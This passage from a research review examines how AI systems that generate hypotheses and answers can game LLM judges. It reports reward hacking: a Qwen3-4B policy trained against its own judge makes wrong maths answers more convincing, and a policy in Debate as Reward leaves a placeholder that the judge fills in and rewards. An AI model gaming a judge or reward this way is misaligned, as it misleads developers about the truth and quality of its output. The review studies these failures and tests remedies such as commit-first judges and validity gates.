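| HPOBench | Sonnet | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
| HPOBench | Opus | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
| HPOBench | GPT | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

Compared with direct generation, the harness used six to seven times as many tokens and its precision was about half to two thirds lower, while its score from the judge was less than two points higher. Yang and Shi had pre-registered a prediction that precision would fall by at least 20 percentage points while the judge's score rose.

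The optimiser produced a selection rule that favoured uncertain hypotheses, those on which "an informed expert could plausibly bet on either direction". This rule probably explains part of the loss, even though the optimiser was not aimed at finding false hypotheses. If both directions are equally plausible and there may also be no meaningful effect, fewer than half of such hypotheses will be true on average.

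### What the judge was rewarding

Before any optimisation, Yang and Shi compared the judge's novelty ratings in 72 runs with a prior, the probability that other language models assigned to each hypothesis without seeing the results. The judge's rating for a set had a correlation of −0.58 with the average prior of its hypotheses, and −0.74 when a corrected version of the prior was used. The judge therefore tended to rate a set as more novel when other models gave its hypotheses lower probabilities of being true. These correlations don't show whether the sets rated more novel actually contained fewer true hypotheses.

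The quality rating, which made up half of the judge's score, had a correlation of +0.53 with the number of true hypotheses, whereas the novelty rating favoured doubtful ones. When GPT later judged the sets that Opus had judged, it rated the optimised ones higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and GPT's total score rose by at most 0.33 points. A developer who looked only at the total would have missed the fall in quality, just as FlowPIE's combined score could rise while feasibility fell.

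The style of the explanations does not account for all of the judge's preference. Each hypothesis came with a one-sentence explanation, and the harness included instructions on how to write it. When Yang and Shi removed these explanations, the judge still clearly preferred the optimised sets in four of the six comparisons. But the judge's scores for individual runs were very unreliable. When Opus rated the same sets again, the correlation between old and new totals ranged from −0.22 to 0.62, so only the averages are informative.

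### Did the hypotheses get worse, or just harder?

The harness banned the kinds of hypothesis that are most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, hypotheses about what a change replaces are true 27.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for those whose condition removes another connection and 6.7% for all others. Direct generation almost never proposed hypotheses from this last group, but they made up between 74% and 89% of the optimised hypotheses. Part of the loss of precision is therefore the base-rate effect expected from any move towards less obvious claims.

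To check for a further loss, Yang and Shi compared hypotheses of the same type. On NAS-Bench-201, the only type that both the optimised harness and direct generation used often was one in which the condition removes another connection. Within that type, Sonnet's precision was 49% with the optimised harness and 65% with direct generation, and Opus's was 52% and 89%. GPT's precision differed little, at 62% and 66%, and the harness produced only 26 such hypotheses with GPT.

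HPOBench provides clearer evidence. All the optimised hypotheses there were of the least obvious type, which direct generation also used often. Within this type, the precision of optimised hypotheses was 43% for Sonnet (against 80% with direct generation), 42% for Opus (against 96%) and 35% for GPT (against 82%). The change of type can't explain these gaps, but the type is broad, and the harness may have moved towards harder hypotheses within it.

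The optimised hypotheses were still much better than random guesses. On NAS-Bench-201, between 22% and 40% of those in the least obvious group were true, against the 6.7% expected by chance. If testing is cheap, a laboratory might prefer them to the more obvious ones. The judge's score would not help it decide, because the score rose without reflecting how many true hypotheses were lost. Yang and Shi also stress that they tested only one harness from one optimiser run, so their result shows that optimising for a judge can reduce precision, but not how often it does.

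### A selection rule that kept precision

The same optimiser did better when its score depended on whether the hypotheses were true. Here, it earned a point for each hypothesis that was true and that other models had rated less than 50% likely. In the harness it found, the model drafts 30 hypotheses and is then told in a separate prompt to keep the ten that it considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to rate below 50%. Once the optimiser has found this rule, the model can apply it without access to the true answers.

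To measure the benefit, Yang and Shi calculated how many more of a run's hypotheses were true than a panel of other models expected:

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h)$$

$T_h$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ is true and 0 if it is false. $\pi_h$ is the panel's probability that $h$ is true, adjusted to match how often such hypotheses are true. A true hypothesis with $\pi_h = 0.3$ adds 0.7 to $R$, and a false one subtracts 0.3.

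For Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, the new harness raised $R$ by 1.77 per run over direct generation, and precision rose from 79% to 83%. Drafting more hypotheses was not enough to produce this gain, which disappeared when the selection prompt asked instead for the ten hypotheses most likely to be true. Choosing ten at random from the same drafts would have given an $R$ of 1.32, compared with 2.87 for the actual selection.

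This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. Yang and Shi noticed the harness among 19 evaluations, then confirmed the gain with one generator on one benchmark. Without the ten hypotheses that contributed most, the gain over direct generation nearly vanishes, although removing the best contributors will weaken any result. The largest contribution came from avoiding the example about connection 2. The panel rated that example at 0.97 and it misses the threshold by 0.07 points, so avoiding it is hardly a discovery. It is also unclear whether the model follows the rule as written. When Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet for its probabilities, only 27% of the hypotheses it had kept were given at least 55%, compared with 45% of those it had discarded.

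Even a score that includes truth can reward a loss of precision. Ten obvious hypotheses with an average $\pi$ of 0.8, of which eight are true, give an $R$ of 0. Ten doubtful hypotheses with an average $\pi$ of 0.15, of which three are true, give an $R$ of 1.5. On NAS-Bench-201, the judge-optimised harness raised $R$ for Sonnet and GPT in this way while precision collapsed. Yang and Shi therefore count a gain in $R$ as an improvement only if precision stays at or above 80% of the comparison's. In their study, optimising only for the number of true hypotheses led instead to more predictable ones.

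Yang and Shi's original measure of surprise also had a flaw. They asked the panel only for the probability that a change has a higher effect under the condition, and treated the remainder as the probability of a lower effect, even though it also included the probability of no meaningful effect. As a result, no true hypothesis that predicted a lower effect could count as surprising, although more than half of the true hypotheses predicted one.

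The flaw made Opus appear to improve when it could read the results of 100 low-compute experiments on NAS-Bench-201 before proposing hypotheses. Its measured number of surprising true hypotheses rose from 1.08 to 2.12 per run, but nearly all of the rise came from proposing more hypotheses in the one direction that the measure could reward. When Yang and Shi asked the original panel about all three outcomes, the gain disappeared, though a gain of 1.42 per run appeared when they added GPT to the panel. Pre-registration did not prevent the error because the flaw was already in the plan.

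### Training a model to convince a judge

Unlike Yang and Shi, who changed only a model's instructions, Zhou trained the model. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions, then judged them without a reference answer. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. Zhou repeated this process for two rounds and calls it self-play because the same model writes and judges the answers.

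To track real accuracy, Zhou compared each final answer with the correct one from the dataset. Zhou didn't use the results in training or show them to the policy or the judge. Accuracy on 1,319 test questions stayed near 20% while the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%.

The size of the gap depends on accuracy. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, its pass rate $p$ is $at + (1-a)f$. Subtracting the accuracy gives

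$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

With 20% accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can be at most 80 percentage points. Zhou measured about 74, so the judge was accepting nearly everything. This form of the bound can't be falsified, although Zhou says it can, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. The version that uses accuracy before training could fail, but only if accuracy then fell. The bound is more useful for identifying tasks that leave room for a large gap. On a related set of questions where the model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points.

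A control supports the conclusion that the judge's reward caused the rise. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy increased by about 3 points and the judge's approval was not inflated. The wrong answers also became more convincing. On a 128-question subset, a copy of the judge from before training accepted 65% of the initial wrong answers and 89% of those after one round. The newly convincing answers were shorter on average, so the judge was not simply rewarding length.

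The effect does not always occur. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, which started at about 24% accuracy. The judge's pass rate rose significantly in three runs but not in the other two.

### Why a panel of three judges did not help much

Judges that were not used in training also accepted wrong answers. Zhou formed a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which accepted an answer only if all three did. In one training run, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 44% to 55%. Over three runs, the average after training was 65%.

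A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose a panel accepts an answer only if all three of its judges do, and each judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers that look convincing and 10% of the other wrong answers. If half of the wrong answers look convincing, each judge accepts 50% of all wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the panel would accept 12.5%, but because the same answers tend to fool all three, it accepts about 36%. If training then makes every wrong answer look convincing, the panel accepts 73%.

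Zhou found such a pattern, but shared mistakes explain only part of it. In the run where the panel accepted 55%, its strictest member accepted 57% by itself, so the other two made almost no difference. Even if the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%, because each judge was already too lenient. Training directly against the panel raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and raised that of a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

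Having models argue may work better than having them vote. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) reports that training two models to argue against each other before a judge can reduce reward hacking. Zhou did not test debate but considers it a separate mechanism, because an opponent can point out an error that the judge would have missed.

### Making the judge answer first

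Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before evaluating the policy's, and accept only a matching one. On the 128-question subset, this reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, from 71.9% when the judge was only told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

This works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. Zhou concludes that judges fail because the answer they see influences them, not because they lack ability. That is plausible, but the remedy both makes the judge answer first and replaces a subjective score with a strict comparison of two answers. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

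A stricter version hides the policy's answer from the judge entirely. When used as the reward during training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy in mathematics did not improve.

Making the judge commit to its own solution first also fails as a remedy if the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming tasks and let a judge choose among them. When the same small model was the judge, the gap between its approval and the results of hidden tests grew, without any training, from 20 points for a single program to 59 for the program it chose from 16. Committing to a solution first reduced a larger judge's gap from 38 points to 23, but it raised the small judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong.

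### How much of this applies to research hypotheses?

Zhou's judge rewarded answers for looking correct. A novelty judge may instead push a model towards claims that look unfamiliar. But rewards for hypotheses often combine both criteria, as Owkin's did, and an invented gene with a convincing mechanism can score well on each. Training on such a reward would probably lead a model to make false claims of this kind, but Zhou's experiment did not test this.

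In the main experiment, Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy near 20% by preventing it from reasoning at length on questions it could otherwise mostly answer. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often such hacking occurs in ordinary mathematics training. With new hypotheses, accuracy can be low without any such restriction. If only 5% of them are true, as in the earlier base-rate example, the gap could be at most 95 points. However, in two of the five Gemma runs, training did not widen the gap even though accuracy was low.

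Of the remedies, commit-first transfers least well to open research questions. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems, while the policy, which could not reason at length, solved about 20%. On an open question, the judge doesn't have the answer either, so its error rate no longer usefully limits false positives. If the judge and the policy have learned the same error from the literature, the judge will approve it. The judge will also reject any true hypothesis it did not generate itself, probably including the most original ones. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or an executable test instead of an answer.

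Yang and Shi showed that optimising instructions for judged novelty and quality can make hypotheses true less often. Zhou showed that training a model's weights against a judge can make the model's errors more convincing. Neither experiment involved training a model's weights with a novelty reward and then checking whether its hypotheses were true. The Shanghai team trained with such a reward but reported no measure of truth. *Debate as Reward*, which also describes training an idea generator, reports a trade-off between novelty and feasibility, but a feasible idea can still be wrong.

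Yang and Shi's work also provides no direct evidence about invented genes or other fabricated entities, because its hypotheses could refer only to connections, operations and settings that exist in the tables. A model could be wrong about these but could not earn credit for novelty by inventing one.

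## Can a reward check a claim before it counts the claim as new?

A developer can withhold the novelty reward until a proposal passes a check. How much this helps depends on what the check can establish, which ranges from whether a gene exists to whether a theorem is true.

### Sums, products and gates

A developer could score each proposal from 0 to 1 for novelty and for validity (how likely it is to be true). The table compares three ways of combining the scores, using made-up numbers for an invented hypothesis and a sound but modest one.

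| Proposal | Novelty | Validity | Equal-weight sum | Product | Gate at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sound idea | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Adding the novelty and validity scores gives the invention a higher reward than the sound idea, while multiplying them puts the sound idea slightly ahead. If the model learns to make the invention a little more convincing and its validity score rises to 0.25, the invention gets the higher reward under multiplication too. A gate is a condition that an output must meet before it can earn any novelty reward. If the gate requires a validity score of 0.5, the invention earns nothing, however new it looks.

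Once a proposal passes a gate's validity threshold, extra validity doesn't raise its reward, so a proposal that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.5 for validity gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.8 and 0.95. A strict gate can also leave the model little to learn from. If only 5% of proposals pass, about two thirds of GRPO's groups of eight contain no passing proposal, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every reward is 0.

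Whether the gate removes the incentive to invent depends mostly on its error rates. Suppose it passes 80% of sound ideas and 30% of inventions, like the judge in the earlier base-rate example. With the novelty scores from the table, an invention still earns more on average (0.30) than a sound idea (0.24). The gate would have to pass fewer than 24% of inventions for sound ideas to earn more.

### Where the gate comes from

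Researchers in evolutionary computing, where a program breeds solutions by copying and varying the promising ones, used gates of this kind before anyone trained language models to propose hypotheses. Novelty search selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they perform. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) proposed a version with minimal criteria, by analogy with natural evolution, where all successful organisms must survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) gives the simplest form of the rule, which scores a candidate only on novelty if its fitness (its performance on the task) is above the criterion, and gives it zero otherwise.

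*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) compares searches for novel house designs in a simulated game world, with and without a minimum fitness requirement. The search without one found about 181 novel houses on average, but the average fitness of its population was only 0.033. Searches that required a fitness of at least 0.1 or 0.2 found about 62 novel houses. A developer who counted only novel houses would have concluded that the requirement made the search worse.

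The threshold can also rise during the search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a method in which the threshold starts at the lowest possible fitness, so every candidate passes at first, and then never falls. A similar schedule might help a language model that rarely passes a strict gate early in training. But these programs can measure fitness by running a simulation, and there is no comparable way to check whether a hypothesis about liver cancer is true.

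### Does earlier research support the claim?

The simplest way to check a hypothesis is to confirm that the things it names exist, as Owkin's gene table does for genes. False claims about real genes still pass, so a stricter check tests whether earlier research supports the reasoning behind the hypothesis.

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, tested such a check with a benchmark called TruthHypo. It contains 2,024 questions about how two things, such as a chemical and a gene, are related. The correct answers come from a database of relations extracted from biomedical papers. The benchmark uses only relations that appear in several recent papers but in none from before 2023, so the models could not look them up in the older literature. It also includes pairs with no relation in the database, which it treats as unrelated. If such a pair has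 a relation that nobody has discovered, a model that guessed it would be marked wrong.

The detector, KnowHD, splits the reasoning behind a hypothesis into individual claims. For each claim, it retrieves older papers, entries from the database, or both. A language model then decides whether this material fully supports the claim. The share of supported claims is the hypothesis's groundedness.

Better-grounded hypotheses were more often right. Given both papers and database entries, GPT-4o-mini answered 61.0% of the chemical–gene questions correctly. Where its groundedness was above 80%, it answered 72.8% correctly, so more than a quarter of its best-supported hypotheses were wrong. Choosing the best-grounded of five attempts raised average accuracy over all questfrom 59.9% for a single attempt to 63.4%. Without outside material, however, a majority vote among the attempts did slightly better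 than choosing by groundedness.

Xiong and colleagues also gave two experts 54 pairs of freely worded hypotheses, with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis in each pair, and asked which was more likely to be true. The experts chose the well-grounded one 59.3% of the time, equivalent to 32 of the 54 pairs. Fifty-four coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 is what a one-sided test gives for 108 independent choices, but these choices weren't independent because both experts judged the same pairs. Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

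Groundedness is also hard to reconcile with novelty, because older papers can support the background to a really new claim but can't fully support the claim itself. If a proposal makes four well-known claims and one new one, its groundedness is 80%. Adding ten textbook facts raises it to 93% without giving the new claim any more support. A model trained to pass this gate might therefore learn to pad its reasoning, though this is an inference from the formula that the study didn't test.

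### Many hypotheses fit the same observations

A program can check a hypothesis against data instead of against papers. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a program can do this exactly. In one task, a model sees a grid from above and has to propose a structure of stacked blocks that matches the view. Blocks can't float. If four squares are occupied and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, $3^4 = 81$ structures fit the view. All 81 would pass this check, although only one can be the structure that someone actually built.

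Chen and colleagues found the same thing with real genetic data, where more than 100 hypotheses remained consistent with the observations. A check of this kind rules out hypotheses that contradict the data, but it can't distinguish among the rest.

A novelty reward is useful here. The benchmark measures validity (the share of proposals that fit the observations), uniqueness (the share that differ from the model's earlier proposals) and recovery (the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model finds). As the number of fitting hypotheses grew, models often kept proposing the same few, so uniqueness and recovery fell while validity stayed high.

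Chen and colleagues explain why drawing more samples doesn't help much. Suppose every proposal fits, and a model puts a total probability $\alpha$ on its $K$ favourite hypotheses. The expected number of different hypotheses it finds in $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[C_N] \le K + N(1-\alpha)$$

If a model's ten favourite hypotheses share 99% of the probability, 100 attempts will find at most 11 different hypotheses on average. A reward for uniqueness could make the proposals more varied, but it would also count proposals that contradict the data. Recovery counts a proposal only if it is valid and different from earlier ones, so rewarding recovery would amount to a novelty reward gated on validity.

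### A bonus for unusual correct answers

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, added such a gate to training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with a program checking each solution, and then tested it on hard mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at the puzzles, but also made it nearly stop trying out tentative ideas and backtracking from them, which helps when a first approach fails.

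To preserve variety, they added a bonus for unusual reasoning. The novelty score $s$ of an answer is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. An average over the whole answer would hardly vary, because answers ran to about 25,000 tokens and most of those were routine. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{base}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

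where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ among the correct answers to the same puzzle. The last factor is the gate, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even gibberish therefore earns no bonus unless the final solution is right. The gate doesn't cover the reasoning itself, so a model could in principle collect the bonus by adding strange remarks on the way to a correct solution.

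After ordinary training, the model solved 29% of 100 olympiad-style problems at least once in 32 attempts. With the bonus, it solved 36%. The share of single attempts that succeeded barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%, so the bonus seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve without making it more reliable.

The evidence for even this is modest. Both models solved the same 20 problems. The model trained with the bonus solved another 16, and the ordinary model solved another 9. If each of those 25 problems were equally likely to be solved by either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also used the version of the bonus model that did best in mathematics, which favours the bonus unless they chose the ordinary model in the same way. Results were mixed on the puzzles used for training. Accuracy on Bridges puzzles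 was 46% with the bonus and 79.5% without it, while accuracy on Pattern puzzles was 67% with the bonus and 53.5% without it.

The experiment shows that a reward for novelty can be kept from encouraging false answers if a program can check them against the correct ones. But the novelty was in the method used to reach a solution, while a hypothesis generator has to produce new conclusions.

### A statistical test as the gate

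For hypotheses about data, the check can be a statistical test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) presents ExperiGen, a system that looks for patterns in material such as online arguments and news headlines. One language model proposes a hypothesis, for instance that longer counterarguments are more persuasive. Another chooses what to measure, runs the test and reports the result, and the first can then refine the hypothesis. Accepted hypotheses go into a bank. For each new starting hypothesis, the first model is prompted to propose one that is plausible and unlike those already in the bank.

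The novelty term is an instruction in a prompt, not a reward used in training. Removing it still cut the number of statistically significant hypotheses by about 44%, from 18 to 10 on news headlines and from 16 to 9 on deceptive reviews. Without the instruction, the model kept returning to variations of the two or three most obvious patterns. Asking for plausibility and novelty together resembles the sum in the table above, but here the combination only decides what to test, and an implausible idea still has to pass the test.

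The test mattered even more than the novelty instruction. When Sengupta and colleagues replaced the test with a rule that accepted any hypothesis that predicted outcomes with more than 60% accuracy, only five significant hypotheses remained on each dataset.

A system that tests many hypotheses will find some significant by chance, and an instruction to seek novelty encourages it to try more kinds. ExperiGen accounts for the refinements of a single starting hypothesis with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four refinement steps, a result needs a p-value below $0.05/4 = 0.0125$. But the correction does not account for the number of starting hypotheses. If a system tried 30 of them, all false, with four independent tests each, it would run 120 tests and accept 1.5 false hypotheses on average. The chance of accepting at least one would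 be about 78%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.0004.

Each refinement also depends on what the previous test found in the same data, so the system can follow a chance pattern and describe it more and more precisely. The best protection is to test on data that the search has not touched. Sengupta and colleagues count a hypothesis as significant only if it passes a corrected test on held-out data, so the figures of 18 and 16 are more trustworthy than you would expect from the rule inside the loop.

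Even a perfect correction only protects against chance. An earlier system found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts Republican speakers in the US Congress, with a p-value below 0.001. But most uses of the phrase come from the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. ExperiGen found the same pattern, but the effect vanished when it took the session into account, and reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. Testing on held-out speeches from the same sessions would not have revealed the problem.

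ExperiGen's tester can also get the statistics wrong. On 20 hypotheses from published studies, the default model, Qwen3-32B, correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. These results suggest how often it misses real effects, but they don't measure how often it accepts false ones. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5%, compared with 20–25% for earlier systems.

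With these reservations, a statistical test screens out false hypotheses far better than a typical judge. If 5% of novel hypotheses are true, and a test detects 80% of real effects with a false-positive rate of 5%, then 46% of the hypotheses that pass are true, compared with 12% for the judge in the earlier base-rate example. But a hypothesis that passes the test may already be known to science. ExperiGen compares hypotheses only with its own bank, and a literature search across all the datasets showed that about 60% of its significant hypotheses were already documented.

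### When the check is a proof

Mathematics has the strongest check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies every step. If a reward requires an accepted proof, a false statement gets no reward.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports a small experiment in which an exact check stayed reliable when used to choose from many candidates. For each task, the researchers generated many short programs and picked one, either by running them all on test cases or by using a learned scorer that used only surface features. When they ran the programs, the share of test cases that the chosen program got right rose from 8% with one candidate to 83% with 2,048. With the learned scorer, that share peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% by 2,048, though in a larger version of the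 experiment it levelled off instead of collapsing. A proof checker is also an exact check, but the paper says nobody knows how to put a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into formal terms.

Even in mathematics, a proof establishes only the formal statement, and there are several ways for a worthless statement to pass.

It may be trivial, like the sum of two 30-digit numbers.

A claim may be true but vacuous, which means that its conditions can never be met. For example, "every prime divisible by 6 is larger than a billion" is true because no prime is divisible by 6. When the conditions are complicated, the contradiction between them can be hard to see, and a program that measures difficulty by failed proof attempts might rate the claim as deep.

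A formal statement may also not mean what its reader thinks. In Lean, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, a convention that saves users from treating division by zero separately. A model rewarded for surprising theorems could prove things about division by zero that look sensational but only restate this convention. More often, a mistake in translating a famous problem into a formal statement makes the problem much easier, and the model proves the easier version.

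Some of these problems are easy to fix. A developer can reject any statement that a simple automatic prover can prove, and can require a checked example that meets all the statement's conditions. But checking that a formal statement expresses the intended idea takes an expert or an LLM judge, which brings back the errors that the proof was meant to remove.

### Can a reward recognise an interesting conjecture?

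A developer who can check whether theorems are true still has to decide which ones to reward. One option is to reward difficulty only for statements with an accepted proof, but a model can still make hard statements that are of no interest to anyone. For example, it could multiply two secret 300-digit primes and state that the product has a factor in a certain range. The model can prove this immediately by giving the factor, while a prover that doesn't know the factor will almost certainly fail. The statement is then new, proved and as difficult as the measure allows.

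Another option is to reward a theorem for being useful, for instance by shortening the proofs of other theorems. The secret factor would earn nothing, because no other proof needs it. The score depends heavily on which other theorems are counted. If the model may choose them, it can invent a family of pointless statements that support each other. If the developer takes them from existing mathematics, the reward will favour tools for known problems and may miss a conjecture that opens a new area.

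Developers can also restrict the model to questions that people have already asked. This avoids most trivial statements, but it removes a large part of what a hypothesis generator is for, which is choosing the question.

A proof doesn't establish novelty either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, which is useful, but a reward that relied on the website's list would have counted all ten as discoveries.

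### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. The release is a large collection of new claims, only some of which have passed a proof checker, though it was not an experiment with a novelty reward. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

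Problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, instead credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

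The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because few people can have read most of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. A complete formal proof would expose a sign error that breaks an argument.

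The unformalised results also raise a version of the multiple-testing problem. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that OpenAI made thousands of attempts and published the results it considered significant enough. Anyone who picks the most convincing of many unchecked proofs will also pick some convincing mistakes, whereas a formally checked proof is valid however many other attempts failed. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well.

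An LLM judge doesn't help much with what remains. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent claims, and it called the result a serious hallucination. This doesn't prove the result wrong, as 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) notes, and a judge that rejects claims for being extraordinary will also reject true ones.

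Some manuscripts are hard for people to judge too. A colleague of Lee's could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other researchers better. A Lean proof can show that an unreadable result is true, but mathematicians still have to work out what it means and whether it matters.

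It is also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suggested that the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model is already proposing conjectures as well as proving them, and the Lean proofs cannot show whether it chooses good ones.

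## Can later papers or experiments decide whether an idea was good?

Few hypotheses outside mathematics come with a proof, and a statistical test needs data that somebody has already collected. A developer can instead base the reward on evidence that doesn't come from the judge, such as a later paper with the same idea, citations, or the result of an experiment. Only the experiment tests whether the idea works, but it takes the longest and costs the most.

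### Rewarding a match with an unseen paper

*Debate as Reward* rewards a model for proposing the same core method as an accepted paper, and doesn't score novelty. The team collected papers accepted at two machine learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, and had language models write out the research question behind each one without giving away the solution. The model being trained, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, proposes a method for answering the question. A judge compares the proposal with the paper's abstract, and the reward is 1 if the core method matches and 0 if it doesn't.

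The team chose this design because language models are better at recognizing that two texts describe the same method than at judging whether a method is new. To account for novelty, the team used only papers that appeared after the policy's training data ended, so a policy that proposes the published method has probably worked it out rather than remembered it. An invented mechanism gets no reward unless a real paper proposes the same one.

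The policy still learned to earn the reward without proposing an idea. The team tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge and saw proposals that were far too long, too vague, or very specific but irrelevant. In one case, the policy left a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge could see the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own version with the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

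To find out how often the judge made such mistakes, seven experts labelled 177 proposals from several training runs, including some that had exploited the judge. A judge that decided in a single call had a precision of 0.85 and recognised 49% of the real matches. The final judge consists of three copies of GPT-OSS 120B. Two "analysts" break the proposal and the abstract down into technical parts and argue about whether they match, and an "evaluator" reads the argument and decides. This judge had a precision of 1.00 but recognised only 30% of the real matches. The team accepted the lower recognition rate because failing to reward a good proposal does less harm than rewarding a trick, which the policy will then repeat.

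The final judge's perfect precision rests on few cases. The reported rates imply that about 56 of the 177 proposals were real matches and that the judge accepted about 17 of them. Getting 17 out of 17 right is compatible with a true precision of about 84%, roughly that of the single-call judge. The team ran each judge five times, but always on the same proposals, which it had also used to choose among the judges. The proposals came from completed training runs, so they can't include tricks that a policy might discover while training against the final judge.

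About a third of the proposals in the benchmark were real matches. If only 5% were real matches during training, the lower base rate would reduce the single-call judge's precision from 0.85 to about 0.39.

Experts rated ideas on 30 open questions from doctoral students without knowing which system had written them. The trained model's ideas scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model. The untrained model scored slightly higher on feasibility, 3.29 to 3.13. But the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model wrote only one, so training may not explain the whole gain. The scores also reflect opinions of the proposals rather than results from carrying them out.

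### Good ideas that nobody published

A research question usually has several good answers, and the published paper contains one of them. Suppose there are ten, and a policy always proposes one at random. It would match the paper 10% of the time, and a judge that recognises 30% of matches would reward it 3% of the time. About 78% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain no rewarded proposal, even though every proposal was good.

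In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) give partial credit instead. They train three agents to look for gaps in earlier work, develop ideas and write proposals, using 14,500 machine learning papers from 2026. An output must first pass checks on things such as its structure and citations. It then earns credit for matching the choices made in the human-written paper, for citing the same literature and for its quality as rated by an LLM judge that doesn't see the paper. Each of these three components makes up about 28% of the reward, and the remaining 15% is for following the rules of the task. A good proposal that differs from the paper can now earn some reward, but only by relying on the kind of judgment that comparison with the paper was supposed to replace.

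Liu and colleagues also remove all measured results from the papers they use as targets, so the agents learn to match what researchers decided to try, regardless of how well it worked.

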